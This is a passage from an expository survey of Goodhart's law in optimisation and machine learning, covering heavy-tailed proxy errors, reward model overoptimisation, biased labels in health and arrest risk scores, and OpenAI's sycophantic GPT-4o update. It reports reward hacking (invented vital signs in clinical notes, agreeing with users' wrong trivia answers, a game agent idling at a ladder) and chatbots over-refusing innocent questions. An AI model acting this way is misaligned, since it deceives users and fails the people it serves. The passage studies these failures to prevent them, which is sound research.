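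If the goal is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the density of the error falls as $x^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 3$ and not equal to 4, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among top scorers. They call this a strong Goodhart's law. A candidate with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass, and when a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, the excess tends to be proportional to that threshold. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates. In their calculation for $\beta = 3.5$, the expected goal first rises as selection becomes stricter, then drops sharply and returns to its value without selection.

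When goal and error both follow power laws with exponents above 3, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches one, because extreme scores mostly reflect extreme quality. If the error does, the correlation turns negative. The theorem doesn't cover exponents that are equal or differ by exactly 2. The correlation may turn negative only under very strong selection; in one example, this happens only when the designer picks about one candidate in four million.

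Their last theorem lets the error depend on the goal. Maximising $M$ can then send the expected value of the goal to minus infinity, even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. The construction gives the worst candidates the heaviest-tailed errors, so the highest scores come from those candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example of dependence, though not a general theorem. The goal is exponential with mean one, and the error follows a power law overall but tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold $m$ rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. They reserve "strong" for this outcome, so their term is stricter than the one from 2024. If the density of the error falls as $x^{-b}$, the expected goal falls in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$. With $b=3$, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to a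 quarter. In this example, a lighter tail (larger $b$) makes the decline faster, so heavier tails aren't always worse when the error depends on the goal.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how badly a well-correlated measure can mislead. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and chose among them using a measure that underestimated how much users' tastes would drift towards what they had already been shown. Across all versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. But the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal.

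For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest not selecting a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation. Even at $\rho = 0.99$, this rules out selecting anything stricter than the top 14%. That limit would be far too cautious for normal errors, but designers rarely know which kind of error they have, because finding out requires observing the true objective for the most extreme candidates.

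### Over-optimised reward models

Comparing experiments requires a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that $\pi_0$ would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

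Picking the best of $n$ samples, or best-of-$n$, has an exact value. Let $u$ be an output's percentile under the proxy, between 0 and 1. The initial policy spreads $u$ evenly, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over winning outputs. The average of $\log u$ for a winner is $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

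if there are no ties. Best-of-100 comes to 3.6 nats and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. Because the number grows so slowly, developers who want more optimisation use reinforcement learning. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats this way before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need $n$ of about 60,000 to get that far.

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies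 and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

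Larger proxy models and more data both raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to get similar results, so divergence is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

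With independent normal errors, the gold score should rise whenever the proxy score does. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms was at work.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The pairs for comparison are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. With $N$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

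$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}.$$

Either term can be the bottleneck. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the initial one can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $N$ comparisons involve at most $2N$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant on average. The best of $k$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean, so the limit set by the data rises very slowly with $N$. Even with $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

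Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They recommend letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The theory explains why gains run out, but not why the true reward falls afterwards. In the case they construct to show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, extra optimisation doesn't help, but it doesn't reduce the gain below a guaranteed level either.

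### Objectives that leave something out

An error term does not specify the source of the error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a common source, where people care about several things that compete for the same resources but the proxy covers only some of them.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers' proxy rewards only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, giving a utility of 18.8. As the algorithm shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal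 5. The algorithm continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and the other two are zero. By then the proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1, and utility has fallen to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of such an incomplete proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. A further condition determines whether every such proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low. They assume that utility and the resource constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The condition is that, for every $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded) when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. If it holds, then for any $u$, however low, optimising any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below, provided that an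 omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, some incomplete proxies do not have this effect.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition misses the point. His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, whose sum is utility. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising happiness alone leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it slightly, from 4, for someone who starts at (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish harmful optimisation from beneficial optimisation. It also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can still do harm when utility has one.

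Neth's replacement compares the end point with the status quo. Suppose some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Then optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. This condition is close to restating the conclusion, but it gives designers a more useful question to ask, namely whether they would accept the best possible proxy score if everything they hadn't measured fell to its minimum.

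### Means rewarded as ends

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much, such as rewards for steps that are valuable only because of where they lead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $B$. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

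With $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns an average of $\epsilon(B-1)/(1+2\epsilon) = 0.97$ per step. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives +5 because being there is a sign of progress. Under the proxy, an agent that keeps moving on earns 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5. The optimal policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

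Their theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward with the state's value, the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state on. If the share of value in the mix stays above a fixed minimum, however small, the optimal policy under the proxy earns −1 per step for large enough $B$ and small enough $\epsilon$. The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but the authors expect similar trouble wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit.

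Ordinary reward learning can produce such proxies. People who compare two partial sequences of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method treats their choice as a judgement of the rewards so far. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that leads towards a key instead of fetching the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, because good therapists do this early on, but never progresses to the longer periods needed for a cure.

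### Objectives over outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains the most pessimistic of these models. Marklund and colleagues distinguish the designer's reward $r^*$ from the proxy $\hat r$, and ask how much information about $r^*$ the proxy must contain for a very capable agent to be safe. "Consequentialist" here means that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

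They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random will probably achieve nothing, good or bad. An agent that competently maximises an arbitrary reward function will rearrange the world in ways that almost nobody wants. They set a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the average true rewards of these two agents and call anything below it catastrophic. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

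$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\max}$ is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. The number $v$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary function, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that these rewards are independent of what is attainable.

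How worrying this is depends heavily on the numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.001$ and $p_{\max} = 10^{-6}$, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts because they think acceptable outcomes are far rarer than that. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices are unattainable.

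The independence assumption is also very strong. It means that learning one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout, whereas a learned reward model is meant to generalise between similar cases. An extension of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups. The paper argues that the requirement may remain large even then, because the factor $1/p_{\max}$ doesn't shrink if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That seems possible, but the result is better read as describing how competence could become dangerous than as estimating how likely that is.

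### Limiting the optimisation

None of these models implies that a little optimisation is harmful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information about $r^*$ beats uninformed behaviour if the optimisation is weak enough, though their proof doesn't establish how weak it must be. Even fully optimising a proxy can be harmless. For example, if utility is $x + 2y$ and resources limit $x + y$ to 5, with neither below zero, maximising $y$ alone also maximises utility.

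The most common safeguard is to penalise departures from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If true rewards are normally distributed, the argument that limits gains to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also limits losses, so a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can't lower the average true reward by more than that amount. But in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the score at any given divergence.

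When rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL limit can fail entirely. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that, in this case, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. For example, suppose the proxy exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ under the reference policy, so scores above a million have probability $10^{-18}$. A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about $0.001 \times \log(10^{15})$, or 0.03 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two samples. If the high scores are pure error, the true objective hasn't improved.

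Other measures of distance are stricter. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities under the reference policy, then subtracts one. For the policy just described, it is about $10^{12}$. This measure pairs naturally with correlated proxies, which track the goal without necessarily being built from the same ingredients, and which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have studied. Scale $M$ and $G$ to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, with correlation $\rho$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

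$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

This inequality requires finite variances but neither thin tails nor independence. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 raises the goal by at least 0.23. But the bound weakens as the divergence grows. Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 49, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee any improvement, even though best-of-100 works well when errors are normal.

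Another approach is to repair the proxy where optimisation will exploit it. Developers often have experts label a sample of the current model's outputs, then use the labels to correct an automated judge. If the judge overrates only a rare kind of output, an ordinary sample will probably miss it, and training will then find it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose choosing the outputs differently. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected judge, $q$ the distribution of outputs sent for labelling and $\beta$ the optimisation pressure. They prove that

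$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\mathrm{Var}_q(h - r),$$

where regret includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The factor $C$ is large if training could make some outputs common that the labelling sample almost never includes. Their method, envelope sampling, considers a whole range of reward functions near the current judge, finds the highest probability that each output could reach after training on any of them, and samples in proportion to it. This minimises the worst-case value of $C$.

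In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes, and the judge rewarded completeness, including recorded vital signs. When the judge was corrected with eight labelled notes from the ordinary model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Quality, as measured against another language model rather than a physician, rose only from 0.651 to 0.658 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method prevented damage more than it improved the notes.

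In a test of sycophancy, the model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user believed. Training against the uncorrected judge raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 ordinary labels, the rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after 256 envelope labels. These differences are large, but the setting is very simple. The theory also assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the original judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify.

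### Whether proxies as such are at fault

Some philosophers object that proxies can distort the values they stand for, a concern that doesn't depend on tails or resource limits. C. Thi Nguyen describes "value capture", in which a simple metric replaces a richer value. For example, a person who starts counting steps for their health may end up caring about the count itself. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but doesn't think the objection is decisive, because proxies also let people act when the real value is too complicated to measure. Neth asks instead when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

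Neth still concludes that any utility function simple enough to write down will leave out some of what people value, and will eventually fail if somebody maximises it. The usual remedies tend to assume that this difficulty has already been solved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, for example, prove that a designer can reach the best possible state by repeatedly changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least, while holding the others constant. But this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

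"Eventually" matters here because the results Neth relies on describe the end of an optimisation process, not how soon the harm begins. They count against maximising a fixed proxy without limit, but not against using proxies in general. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires knowing whether the true objective is rising or falling, but not its value. A government might notice when a policy starts making things worse, and a company might notice the same about its chatbot, but someone saving for retirement may notice too late.

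## Why a good held-out score does not show that the objective is right

Held-out validation can't detect a wrong objective, however much data it uses. As before, let $R$ be the expected loss against the recorded target $Y$, and $R^*$ the expected loss against the outcome $Y^*$ that people care about. For any parameters $\theta$,

$$R^*(\theta) = R(\theta) + \big[R^*(\theta) - R(\theta)\big].$$

Held-out data labelled with $Y$ estimate only the first term. If the losses on individual cases have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimate of $R$ is 0.01 with 10,000 held-out cases and 0.001 with a million. Neither sample contains $Y^*$, so the term in brackets remains unknown.

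Squared error makes it easier to see what the brackets contain. Write the recorded target as $Y = Y^* + e$, where $e$ is the error in the label. If both risks use squared error, expanding the squares gives

$$R^*(\theta) - R(\theta) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(X)\,e\big] + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every model. If $e$ is pure noise with mean zero, unrelated to the inputs, the first term on the right is zero and the model with the lower proxy risk also has the lower true risk. But if the inputs can predict $e$, training will teach the model to predict it, because this lowers $R$. One model may then beat another on held-out data only because it is better at reproducing the label's errors.

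A held-out score still shows how large a model's errors on the recorded target will be for new cases like the held-out ones, and therefore whether the model learned a real pattern or memorised its training data. It also allows a fair comparison between models meant to predict the same target. Designers need this information because a model that has memorised noise is unlikely to serve any objective.

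### Medical costs and medical needs

Suppose a health system wants to give extra care to the patients with the greatest need, but its records contain only costs. In group A, a patient's cost equals their need. People in group B get less treatment for the same illness, so their cost is 0.7 times their need.

| Patient | Need | Cost | Forecast of a perfect cost model | Forecast of a perfect need model |
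| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From group A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| From group B | 12 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 12 |

The perfect cost model has zero held-out error, but it ranks the patient from group A above the patient from group B, who is sicker. The perfect need model ranks them correctly, but its squared error on the group B patient's cost is 3.6² = 12.96. Designers who choose by held-out score would therefore reject the model they want. If the programme admits everyone with a forecast cost of at least 9, patients in group A qualify with a need of 9, while patients in group B must reach about 12.9.

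*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its care programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

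Unusually, the researchers could see the score, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They first compared the score with its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated on cost, meaning that patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race. A check against costs would have found almost nothing wrong, and the industry checked costs. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

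Comparing the scores with health gave a very different result. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The two comparisons are compatible because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention barriers to care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases as possible reasons, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

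To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers got those numbers without retraining a model. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models on two thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and what share of those patients were Black.

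| Label used for training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model has the highest score for its own label, so these held-out scores can't determine which label to use. The models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on any outcome, but changing the label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The increase is smaller than in the simulated swap, probably in part because the swap used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them from the previous year's claims.

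The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same predictors and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, in which case the real gap in health was larger than the study found. It also identifies the sickest patients, who may not be the ones the programme would help most. But these uncertainties don't justify using cost as the label, because the programme was meant to help patients with complex health needs, and patients with the same score were not equally healthy.

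### More predictors and worse decisions

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, shows that when the label is biased, an extra predictor can improve the held-out score while making the model worse at its real task. This matters because engineers often give a model every available predictor, on the grounds that useless ones will do little harm.

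Their main example is rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there lead to arrest more often, so that person probably committed fewer offences to build the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the person's risk score, when the score should be lower.

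A version of their simulation puts numbers on this. Give every variable a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let past offending affect future offending, and let arrests in each period depend on offending in that period and on how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood. Set the strength of each link to 0.4, and assume that neighbourhood has no effect on offending. The best linear models of future arrests then have these mean squared errors:

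| Predictors | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always predict the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood to the model gives by far the best predictions of arrests, but the model then predicts offending worse than giving everyone the same score would.

The paper's theorem explains when this happens. Let $X$ be the original predictors and $Z$ the extra ones, and let $\hat Y_X$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best possible predictions of the recorded label from each set. Then

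$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z} - Y^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_X - Y^*)^2\big] = G - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},\, Y^* \mid X)\big],$$

where $G$ is the amount by which the extra predictors reduce the squared error on the recorded label. This is the improvement that a held-out test would estimate. If the average covariance is zero or negative, the true error rises by at least $G$. In such a case, the more an extra predictor improves the held-out score, the more harm it does.

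The condition is easier to apply when there is a single extra predictor and the model is linear in it. Among people with the same values of $X$, the predictor should be left out if it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, or if it is uncorrelated with the true outcome. The first correlation can be measured from the data, but the second usually can't. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show why this matters with 25,918 felony cases from a US county, using real rearrests and simulated offending. Leaving out location improved the predictions of offending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It worsened the predictions when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, and nobody can tell from arrest records which assumption is right.

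They also tested the idea on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The data included whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, which served as a measure of need. They compared two models trained to predict costs, one using 150 predictors and the other using only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients with high needs, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

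Extra predictors do help if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, as the same paper proves, so none of this is a general argument for small models. Removing a predictor may also achieve little when other inputs contain the same information. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created a biased label by adding an average of $b$ points for men and subtracting the same average for women.

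Their models never received the applicant's gender as an input. They used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document, and another model could predict gender from these almost perfectly. In the theoretical analysis, the gap between the predictions for a male and a female version of the same application is about $1.8b$ points, plus whatever gap a model trained on the unbiased scores would have. Isley and colleagues instead had language models score each application on hundreds of criteria written by experts, such as coursework and work experience. Models that used only these criterion scores had smaller gaps between men and women and selected applicants with higher original scores.

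### Reward models and held-out preferences

Developers usually validate a learned reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. High accuracy shows that the model can predict such choices. But developers then train a chatbot to maximise the reward, which changes the answers the reward model has to judge. This is why the gold scores eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

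Errors that are rare in held-out data can become common after optimisation. Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that it vastly overrates a feature found in one answer in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so held-out accuracy is at least 99.8%. But if the chatbot writes 1,000 answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected, there is a 63% chance that the selected answer has the feature.

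Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the final result. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after randomly reversing a different fraction of the labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the true objective while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they compared the policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy with a policy $\pi^*$ trained in the same way on the true reward. Their measure was

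$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. A value of 0.8 means that training on the proxy achieved 80% of the available gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was more informative when the test compared very good answers with average ones, probably because training moves the policy towards very good answers. For best-of-$n$, which optimises less strongly, comparisons between average and poor answers were more informative.

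These correlations may be higher than developers would see in practice, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how many random errors their training labels contained, while developers have to choose between reward models that differ in many other ways. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of this kind. Its scores helped identify poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good chatbots. Reward models built from a different base model than the chatbot often failed to improve it, even when they had top scores.

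Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why accuracy can mislead. It counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors don't affect training and others improve it. In the simplest version of their theory, a policy chooses among a fixed set of outputs, and each output $y$ has a score that determines its probability. During training, this score changes at the rate

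$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. A good but rare output therefore gains ground slowly.

For example, suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, compared with 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best output, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output. The average reward is then close to 0.8 and the best output is even rarer, so further progress is extremely slow. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best output's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large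 amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They also identify errors that make little difference. An output with a reward below the policy's average usually loses probability, and how far below hardly matters. Errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces are also unimportant if training is short enough that those outputs stay rare. Rare outputs mattered in the example of the overrated feature because picking the best of 1,000 answers finds them directly, while gradual training has to make them more common first.

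The theory covers only a simple kind of policy with a single prompt, so Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with four small language models and 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true objective. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. Even a perfect list of a reward model's mistakes would not be enough to predict the outcome, because each mistake's effect also depends on the starting policy.

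Developers can learn more by changing the scorer as well as the data. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained chatbots to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, then scored their answers with reward models that were not used in training. When harmlessness had a high weight, the chatbots refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. Testing on new prompts with the original model would not have revealed the problem. A second reward model is also a proxy, though, and may share some of the first one's errors.

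### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed two checks that resemble held-out validation. Offline evaluations tested the model on datasets covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. A/B tests used new conversations with real users, but they shared a measure with the reward, so they partly tested whether the model could earn approval from new people, which a flattering model can do very well.

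OpenAI also attributes the failure to how it combined its rewards. The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, though it doesn't say how much each change contributed. If this assessment is right, testing the changes separately could not have revealed the problem.

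OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy explicitly, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the launch process did not test for it. Some expert testers had doubts about the model. Their judgments depended less on the reward than the A/B tests did, because they compared the model with their own idea of good behaviour. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

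OpenAI, which then had 500 million weekly users, finished rolling out a GPT-4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

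### Whether behaviour can identify an objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on people's choices is enough to reveal what they want, even if an observer can predict every choice perfectly. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

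For every reward function, there is a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy $\pi$. Suppose an investor sells shares after every crash. Perhaps she wants to be rich but panics, or perhaps she cares more about avoiding further losses than about wealth and is acting sensibly. She might even want to be poor and be bad at achieving it. All three explanations can predict the same trades, so held-out trades can't distinguish between them, even though they imply very different advice.

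This resembles the problem that infinitely many curves pass through the same points, which is usually solved by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't solve the problem here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does an agent that wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The program for this second agent has only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. Other absurd explanations are also very simple, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

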